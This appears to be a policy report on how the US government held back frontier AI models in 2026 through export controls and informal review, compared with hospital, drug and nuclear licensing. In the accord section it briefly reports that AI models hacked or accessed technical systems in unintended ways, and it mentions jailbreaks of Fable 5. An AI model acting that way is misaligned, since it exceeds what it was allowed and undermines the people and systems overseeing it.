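In June 2026, the Trump administration disclaimed any power to approve AI models, then used export law to force two of the world's most capable models off the market. India's IT ministry had done nearly the opposite, claiming such a power and then giving it up.

### The order of 2 June

The Commerce Department already had a small office for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration had founded in 2023 under another name. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024. In early May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give it their models before release. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. Companies took part voluntarily, and CAISI could not stop a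 release.

Officials in Washington became more anxious because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Anthropic thought it too dangerous to release publicly and in April gave it only to a few dozen organisations, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. By early May the White House was considering a compulsory review of new models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight, while advisers such as the investor David Sacks warned that overzealous testing would slow companies down (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The White House withdrew a draft order on 21 May. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* attributes weeks of delay to infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the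 programme should be.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computers, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting other officials.

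In the same 60 days, the departments had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

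Because the threshold is classified, a developer has to ask whether a model is covered, and outsiders would not know if the NSA lowered it. The thresholds in the bills in Congress, by contrast, are public. However, the order's remit was narrow at the start, since it covers only cyberattacks.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interpreted section 3(c) as ruling out an "FDA for AI", but pointed out that a mandatory scheme would need exactly this kind of government test for dangerous capabilities. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have required a permit anyway, since the order cited no statute that allowed one. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued when Trump signed the order that it was really setting up an involuntary approval regime, and repeated the argument in the foundation's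 *What Should Be Done* (2026) after the events of the next three weeks. Judged by the order's text alone, that prediction looked like the weakest of the three arguments.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with added safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 itself was available only to vetted customers. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration about jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release, but the company did not.

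At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to stop every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, including its own foreign employees. According to Mondaq, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic disputed the grounds that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only orally. As far as Anthropic could tell, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find similar ones.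 Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, hardly any frontier model could be released.

Officials have given several reasons for the letter. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerability had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own systems were better defended, perhaps in a few weeks (Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a third reported motive, a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That account has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

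These reasons call for different remedies. Better safeguards would deal with a jailbreak, and an apology might restore trust, but no change Anthropic made to the model would have helped if government computers were not ready. A company that receives an order without reasons has to guess which remedy officials want.

### How an export law reached American users

Export lawyers call this type of letter an "is-informed" letter. In it, the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to stop sales to particular Chinese customers. The department doesn't publish the letters, and a public rule often follows.

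According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

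Neither provision covers a sale to an American in the United States, but the department's interpretation of "export" affected Americans anyway. Under a long-standing rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it (a "deemed export"). In the letter, the department treated the models as controlled technology, and letting someone use a model over the internet as releasing that technology to them. Every conversation with a foreign user therefore needed a licence, wherever the user was. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it could comply only by cutting off Americans too.

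Much of this was new. The Biden administration had written a rule in January 2025 to control model weights, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce that rule. Nobody had treated a model itself as a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies rely on these opinions, which are still on the bureau's website. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access. The Act would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, whereas the letter applied equally to a Canadian and a Russian.

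This is a clear case of mandate creep, in which the bureau interpreted its own mandate and gained control over a domestic product without any new decision by Congress. In the government's defense, Congress wrote the provision on emerging technologies broadly because nobody could list those technologies in advance, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

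A court would now interpret the statute for itself, and would probably give little weight to a reading the bureau had contradicted three times. But the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, so a challenger would mainly have to argue that the department had exceeded the statute or the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued partly on statutory grounds. The department withdrew the letter 18 days after sending it, and courts rarely rule on orders that are no longer in force.

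National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Other governments still noticed it. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would harm both the economies that use American AI and the companies that sell it.

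### Getting the models back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick as seeing "significant progress" in his department's work with Anthropic. Officials could approve a list of users for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, which was open to anyone, so the more dangerous model became available again first.

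Four days later, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the two models no longer needed a licence (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). According to DW, he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

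Anthropic had also added a new classifier, a program that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. In its post about the return of Fable 5, Anthropic admitted that the classifier would block harmless requests more often during routine coding. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old ones, the jailbreak was a weak reason for a worldwide shutdown. But CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments by then, so the public can't compare Anthropic's summary with the results.

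Lutnick described what had changed in two ways. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing the bureau's new evaluation of "diversion risks", which is the legal standard. But according to Bove (2026), he wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers use "alignment" for a model that does what its developers intend, so he may have meant something technical. But as a criterion for release, alignment with American interests could cover almost anything.

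Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions after the controls ended. This doesn't count as a refusal, because Anthropic itself had kept Mythos from the public since April. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that on 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but again limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials since before the Anthropic letter. In late June two White House offices asked it to limit the release to customers the government had approved. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The source also said that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to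 have tested and approved the model, and had spoken to Sam Altman for that reason.

OpenAI agreed, and the limited preview began on 26 June. The company sent officials the names of proposed customers and the officials gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default". On social media, Altman called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

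OpenAI had judged that the model did not reach the "critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The government was therefore stricter than OpenAI's rules required, though a developer's rules are not a neutral standard.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had told the company it could go ahead. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI's staff had planned two more weeks of their own attacks on the model before the wider launch, so some of the delay might have happened anyway.

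A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases belonged entirely to the companies. The next day, Altman said on CNBC that the process had been "very productive" and that there were things to improve next time. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, which quotes him, also cites a source who thought the government could have avoided controls on Anthropic if there had been an agreed way to grade the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic called for such a shared standard when it restored Fable 5.

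### The August framework

In late July, shortly before the departments' 60 days ran out on 1 August, Hess still found it unclear how the review would work and which models counted as frontier models. The administration finalised the framework in early August but had not published it when CBS News checked on 10 September. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

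The question about foreign governments mattered most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests many of the same models. Taken literally, the letter of 12 June barred the institute's foreign staff from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The administration later blocked British testing of American models, then reversed that decision in October.

The block affected the British institute, which had found more vulnerabilities than CAISI, at least on the published record. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. It adds that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

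CAISI's position got worse over the year. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had given up shares in the company to take the post. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while they carried out the executive order. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. By November "Super Intelligence" had replaced "AI" in the centre's name, and it had an acting director who also runs its parent institute. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026)). Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money, which it needs, since it gets about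 $10 million a year.

CAISI played only a small part in the decisions about Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer describes the Anthropic decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick. CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but the centre's own evaluations seem to have had little effect.

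### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the heads of several leading companies met Trump at the White House and signed a one-page accord. The companies promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm, and reviews by their boards. They also promised to keep their models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways, a problem that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported over the summer. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't law. He also proposed a ten-member board to oversee AI safety, according to The New Indian Express's *Trump's AI summit*.

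Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

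The force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should have in regulating AI. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). The June order covered only cyberattacks, so in four months the executive branch had widened the set of dangers it was examining without a vote in Congress. New incidents had given it good reason to do so, and the force had asked only for studies, not controls. But if it goes on to recommend reviews for biological risk, the review's remit will have grown without any change in the law.

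Emil Michael, who is responsible for the government's relations with the AI companies, told The Information in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said that in June Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

On 3 December members of the force met the companies that had signed the accord, and they agreed on dates for meeting its commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The White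 House statement, as reported, did not mention any penalty for missing a date.

### Five models and no refusal rate

Journalists and the companies have described how five models fared.

| Model | Delay | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Offline for about 19 days, after three days on sale | New classifier; promises to address security risks | On general release from 1 July |
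| Claude Mythos 5 | 14 days until some customers could use it, 18 until the controls ended | Government approval of users, until the controls ended | Limited to approved American institutions |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days between preview and general release | Government feedback on each early customer; more testing | On general release from 9 July |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | None reported | None reported | On general release from 1 September |
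| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None reported | None reported | Limited to vetted partners |

Nobody can calculate a refusal rate for this review because there is no count of applications or refusals. The White House says companies don't apply for anything. Even the Anthropic order might not appear in the export statistics, since nobody has reported that Anthropic applied for a licence. The department created the requirement, exempted some users from it and then withdrew it, so it may never have ruled on an application.

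Counting delays as informal refusals doesn't produce a meaningful refusal rate. Three of the five models in the table were held back, or 60%, but the table includes them because they made the news. Adding those three to the 40 or so assessments that CAISI had finished by May gives a rate of about 7%, but officials probably raised no concerns about most of the 40, and nobody knows how many models they have reviewed since.

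The most important cases are the hardest to see, because a company might delay a model or remove a capability after an early conversation with officials and describe it as its own decision. The public first heard of the request to OpenAI when The Information reported on a memo Altman had sent to employees.

### Licensing in all but name

Critics on the left and right call the process a licence. The Center for American Progress argues that it is the functional equivalent of licensing because the president now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the government has published no criteria, need not give reasons and provides no appeal. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, says the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. Their agreement is more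 persuasive because they disagree about much else.

The White House's denial is accurate about the executive order. Section 3(c) creates no licence, and OpenAI could legally have launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June. But the order preserves every power that other laws give the departments, including those under export law. Officials can truthfully say that the order requires no permission while using another law against a company that doesn't cooperate.

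The best test of whether the review is voluntary is what happens to a company that refuses, and Anthropic is the only known example. It declined to pause Fable 5 and had to withdraw the model hours later. OpenAI received its request two weeks later and agreed. Altman has not said he agreed because of what happened to Anthropic, and OpenAI had been working with officials since before the letter, so it might have accepted a limited preview anyway. OpenAI's motive matters less since October, when Michael, a senior official, said publicly that the government can use export controls on companies that don't cooperate.

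Some facts fit the White House's account better. Fable 5.1 went on general release with no reported delay, and the delays to the other models lasted less than three weeks. Perhaps officials ask for a pause only when a model's hacking ability alarms them. If so, they would rarely use this power, and most models would be released without a pause. Even then, the review would differ less from a licence than it sounds, because a developer cannot know in advance whether its model will alarm officials.

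### Was Anthropic punished?

Whether officials used the controls to punish Anthropic is a separate question. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", and Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month phase-out of its tools across the government. A federal judge called the label "Orwellian". Lawsuits were still going on when Commerce sent its letter.

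Several facts fit retaliation. The department singled out Anthropic's models without publicly explaining why, though Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. The ban covered citizens of allied countries and the company's own employees, a far broader group than a worry about Chinese intelligence would require. The White House had already removed Burns from CAISI, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. Michael, who now handles the government's relations with Anthropic, says the company's return to the Pentagon is not up for discussion.

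GPT-5.6 is the best evidence against the view that the controls were meant to punish Anthropic. OpenAI had a Pentagon contract and was on good terms with the administration, yet officials held back its model for about as long and for the same stated reason. The government's worry was also real, because a model that finds serious software flaws is useful to spies and criminals. Officials could have kept the controls on Anthropic if they were determined to ruin it, but they lifted them after 18 days, while its dispute with the Pentagon continued, and let Fable 5.1 through in September.

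Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI received a request. Hostility toward Anthropic would explain the difference, but so would the fact that Fable 5 was already on sale and Anthropic had declined to withdraw it. No company on good terms with the White House has released a similar model and refused to withdraw it, so there is no comparable case that could separate the two explanations. Both may have played a part, since officials who were sincerely worried about a jailbreak might still have been less patient with a company they disliked.

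The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its stronger argument is that officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one, and nobody would know because the framework is secret. Cato makes a similar point about speech. It notes that the FTC plans to treat ideological bias in a model as a deceptive practice, and fears that an administration could punish a company for a model it considers too "woke". Neither group has evidence that this has happened, but the lack of evidence is not very reassuring when the process is secret.

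In 2026, an American administration stopped the release of an AI model with a private letter and a 2018 statute, without a new law, a published rule or a court hearing. Three delayed models in one country over six months are too few to show how often it would do so, or whether another president would. Most of the missing evidence is in government files. The two June letters, the August framework and CAISI's test results would show what officials knew about Fable 5 on 12 June, and whether they judged GPT-5.6 by the same standard.

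## Designs meant to limit remit growth and political vetting

Five AI models are too few to show how much politics affects licensing decisions, but American hospital regulators have decided thousands of cases. In 35 states and the District of Columbia, a medical provider needs a "certificate of need" before it opens or expands certain facilities or buys certain equipment. Officials decide whether the area needs the project, a test that gives them nearly as much discretion as "unacceptable risk" would give an AI licensing body.

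### Campaign money and hospital certificates

Stratmann and Monaghan (2017), in *The Effect of Interest Group Pressure on Favorable Regulatory Decisions*, matched about 4,100 applications in Georgia, Michigan and Virginia to campaign gifts made to the governor or state senators within two years of the applicant's first letter to the regulator. In all three states, the governor appoints the officials who make the final decision, and the state senate confirms them. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's averages and estimated gaps.

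| State | Applications approved | Applicants who gave | Approved among those who gave nothing | Approved among those who gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 57% | 43% | 42% | 77% |
| Michigan | 77% | 36% | 74% | 83% |
| Virginia | 51% | 56% | 35% | 63% |

After adjusting for region, year and (except in Michigan) type of project, the gaps were 29, 9 and 24 percentage points. The gifts may not have caused these gaps, because a large hospital chain gives more money than a small clinic and can also afford better consultants, who may charge hundreds of thousands of dollars for a contested application. The study also counts gifts made after the decision.

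Stratmann and Monaghan tried to isolate the effect of the money by looking at gifts to members of Congress from other states. Those politicians have no say over a Virginia hospital, so such gifts should reflect a company's general interest in politics. This method produced even larger effects, including 64 percentage points in Georgia. That would mean giving money raised the chance of approval from roughly 30% to 94%, which is hard to believe. A company that donates across the country is probably also large and has good lawyers, so the method still doesn't isolate the effect of the money. Stratmann and Monaghan also advise caution.

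At least one approval was bought. In 2004, an Illinois hospital planning board told Mercy Health System that it intended to refuse a new facility, then approved the facility. A board member had arranged to share in the builder's earnings, and a major donor to Governor Rod Blagojevich had persuaded other members to change their votes.

Rivals influence these decisions too. *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) describes a study of 262 applications in Kentucky. Among those that went through a full review, officials denied 57% of the applications that somebody opposed and 16% of the rest. Opponents presumably pick the applications that threaten them most, so opposition may not explain the whole difference. In West Virginia, officials denied only 4% of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17% because competitors objected. NIHCR, a health-policy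 research institute, found that board staff felt caught between competing hospitals, and that hospitals treated a certificate as a claim to a territory.

The effects of repeal are less clear. Courtemanche and Garuccio, whose work Kentucky's hospital association funded, conclude that certificate-of-need laws keep out new competitors but find little evidence that they raise prices or hospital profits. One reason may be that the laws also stop existing hospitals from expanding. Pennsylvania repealed its law in 1996, and David Cutler and colleagues found that heart operations then shifted towards better surgeons, though the cost of the new surgical programmes roughly cancelled the benefit. An earlier study, *The Effect of Certificate-of-Need Laws on Hospital Beds and Healthcare Expenditures* (2009), estimated that the laws reduced hospital beds by about 10% and spending by almost 2%. It used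 state data from four years between 1985 and 2000, and states that keep such laws differ from the others in many ways. None of these studies measured whether political favours became rarer after repeal.

### Commissions with protected members

The traditional American defence against political pressure is a commission of several members, drawn from both parties and serving staggered terms. The president can remove them only for misconduct or neglect, so they can refuse a request from the White House without being fired for it.

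Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop compared regulators in many countries in 2013 and found that legal protections of this kind are associated with more independence in practice. They inferred independence mainly from whether an agency's head kept the job when governments changed, so the finding does not show that protected regulators make better decisions. The certificate-of-need figures do not support the idea that spreading a decision among several appointees is enough. The gap between donors and non-donors was widest in Georgia, where the final appeal goes to a panel of five with four-year terms, and narrowest in Michigan, where a single department head decides. With only three states, that may be a coincidence.

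In the United States, Congress can no longer protect the members of a federal licensing commission from being fired at will by the president. President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the FTC in March 2025 because keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, six Supreme Court justices held that this restriction violates the separation of powers because the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The ruling ended what remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected independent agencies. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) notes that the dissent listed the NRC among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt. Trump had already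 fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

The majority also argued that independence doesn't produce neutral experts, because officials who needn't fear the president often become more obedient to Congress. A protected commission may also drift towards the companies it sees every week, and nobody can easily correct it. If it reads its mandate too broadly, a new president has to wait for terms to expire.

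The Court left open the status of the Federal Reserve and of any agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A body that only tested AI models and published the results might fit the second description, though less clearly if it could compel developers to hand over models. A body that could refuse a licence almost certainly would not fit. Congress can still require staggered terms and a mix of parties, but a president may fire the members of one party and leave their seats empty, as happened at the FTC. The ruling doesn't bind the states, so California could still protect members of a state board from being fired if its own constitution allows it.

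### Scientists and the officials above them

Another approach leaves politicians in charge but makes it hard for them to override the agency's scientists. The FDA's handling of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, is one test of this approach. In December 2003 the agency's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 to let pharmacies sell it without a prescription, and the FDA's reviewers agreed. The acting head of the drug centre refused, citing a lack of data on young teenagers. The Government Accountability Office later examined 67 FDA decisions from 1994 to 2004 on ending a prescription requirement, and found that Plan B was the only drug turned down after the advisers had recommended approval.

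The FDA allowed sales to adults in 2006. In December 2011 its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, was ready to drop the age limit for a newer version of the pill, but Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, ordered her not to. No health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA on a drug before. The first refusal came under a Republican president and the second under a Democratic one.

In April 2013 Edward Korman, a federal judge in Brooklyn, called the secretary's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent" and ordered the FDA to lift the age limits. The administration dropped its appeal that June. The law gives the secretary the power to approve drugs, so Sebelius had the authority to intervene. She lost because the written record contained the scientists' reasons and the judge found hers too weak to rebut them.

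Campaigners had first petitioned the FDA in 2001, so the remedy took 12 years, long enough for an AI developer to replace its model many times. A more useful rule for AI would require the testing staff to publish their recommendation before the decision and anyone who overrides it to sign a written explanation.

Such a rule also has a drawback, because the scientists may be wrong. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved a drug for a rare muscular disease against the advice of reviewers who thought the evidence was too weak. Doctors still argue about whether she was right. If staff always had the last word, a cautious team could block a product indefinitely, and voters would have no one to hold responsible.

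The *Slaughter* ruling may also weaken the scientists' position. Gillian Metzger, a law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language is extremely broad and makes no exception for civil servants, although other precedents still protect them. Outside experts are a further safeguard, but an agency can reduce their role. In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent engineers, according to a brief mention in The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

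### Deadlines and approval by default

A deadline limits a regulator's ability to refuse an application by never deciding on it. The largest current trial of deadlines is in nuclear licensing. The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024, set timetables for some reactor reviews and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may keep running, and caps the hourly review fees it can collect. A late decision therefore costs the agency money, but the applicant still has to wait for it.

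The White House made an argument similar to Niskanen's. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) quotes Executive Order 14300 as suggesting that the NRC's hourly fees and slow reviews served to "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development".

Reviews have become faster. In the order's first year, the NRC renewed 18 operating licences and finished one renewal, for the Robinson plant, in a record time of under 12 months. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that the NRC completed its safety evaluation of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming nine months early and 11% under budget. The construction permit followed in March 2026. But TerraPower had applied in March 2024, before either the Act or the order, so its review can't show what the order achieved by itself. The published milestones are also mostly approvals, so a fair test would need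 the number of refused and withdrawn applications as well.

NRC reviewers are under strain. American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reports 33 rules in progress, against a usual three to six a year, and an NRC official said work that normally takes five to seven years would take about two. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* describes unusually high staff losses and a White House plan to cut nearly 200 more jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the most experienced people had left and that interns and fellows would replace them. Rushed FDA reviewers seem to have approved more drugs that later caused safety problems, and a similar effect in reactors might take decades to appear.

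The criteria changed along with the timetable. An earlier version of the NRC's new rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, included a duty to keep public radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". Campbell (2026), in *What Part 53 Previews For Future Rulemakings*, points out that the final version omits it. The agency says its general radiation limits still apply. If approvals rise after 2026, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase comes from faster reviews and how much from easier criteria.

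A November 2026 rule also sets deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. According to National Law Review's *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Final Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026), most of these hearings follow 12-month or 18-month schedules, but the schedules don't cover hearings about an application the NRC has denied, so a company contesting a denial gets no deadline.

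Some developers no longer take their reactors to the NRC first. Orrick's *Beyond Criticality* (2026) reports that three small demonstration reactors started a nuclear chain reaction in June 2026 with the Energy Department's authorisation. One belonged to Valar Atomics, which had joined the lawsuit against the NRC. An October rule lets companies reuse test data from such projects when they apply for a commercial licence. The NRC still has to judge each application independently, but the executive branch has moved an important early step to a department that promotes nuclear power.

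None of these deadlines grants a licence automatically. Under American chemical regulation from 1976 to 2016, by contrast, a manufacturer gave the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days' notice of a new chemical and could start production if the agency did nothing. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the agency had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, and that most notices contained no test data. In 2016 Congress required a positive finding on each chemical before production. From 2017 to 2022 the agency finished fewer than one review in ten within 90 days.

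Approval by default therefore got new products through review quickly, many of them on almost no evidence. Requiring a decision produced a queue, though the new default was only part of the cause, because Congress also demanded more analysis after 2016 without at first providing enough staff. The House bill that would let an AI developer proceed if officials missed a deadline would recreate the older chemical system. It would also allow an administration to quietly help a particular developer by letting the time run out. The speech safeguards in *Freedman* also set a short deadline, but they require the censor to go to court before it expires.

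### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a body's powers on a set date unless the legislature renews them. An agency that has stretched its mandate then needs a majority to keep its powers, whereas normally its opponents would need one to remove them.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act is the best example of how an expiry date can check remit growth. It let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the surveillance court secretly accepted the government's argument that nearly all Americans' phone records were relevant. Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011, when few members outside the intelligence committees understood how officials were reading it. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the programme in 2013. The section was due to expire in June 2015, and Congress banned bulk collection as part of the renewal. The section lapsed in March 2020 when lawmakers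 couldn't agree on another renewal.

Lawmakers renewed the law twice without changing the secret interpretation, then reversed it at a later renewal, after it had become public. A sunset clause for an AI licensing body would work better if the body had to publish every ruling on the limits of its remit some months before the renewal vote.

Sunset clauses can also end a programme that has broad support. In July 2023 the Department of Homeland Security lost its power to enforce security standards at about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate. Companies regulated by an AI licensing body could similarly try to end its powers by delaying their renewal.

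Repeated renewal also gives those companies a less obvious kind of influence. The FDA's authority to charge application fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates review targets with the drug industry. An agency that would lose much of its income next year without a renewal may be reluctant to annoy the companies it is negotiating with.

Approval bodies without an expiry date can outlast their purpose. Congress pressed states to adopt certificate-of-need laws in 1975, partly because insurers then reimbursed hospitals for whatever they spent. Insurers later changed how they paid, and in 1986 Congress repealed the law it had used to press the states. Eleven states had dropped their certificate-of-need laws by 1990. Most of the others still have them, but defenders now justify them mainly as protection for struggling hospitals.

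### Dividing scope, testing and the decision

A body that decides which models it covers, tests them and rules on them can widen its remit and then produce the evidence to justify it. To limit this risk, lawmakers can give these jobs to different institutions.

American nuclear regulation began with one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, that both promoted and licensed reactors. Critics thought it put promotion ahead of regulation, and in 1974 Congress gave licensing to the NRC and moved the rest to what became the Energy Department. The Energy Department's new role in authorising test reactors reverses part of that separation.

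In the EU, the European Medicines Agency assesses a drug and the European Commission makes the legal decision, nearly always as the agency recommends. A commissioner who wanted to favour a company would have to contradict a published scientific opinion. In the US, Audrey Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed with its outside advisers in 22% of votes between 2008 and 2015, and that three-quarters of those decisions were stricter than the advice. Such disagreement is healthy if the agency knows something the advisers don't, and the public can see it either way.

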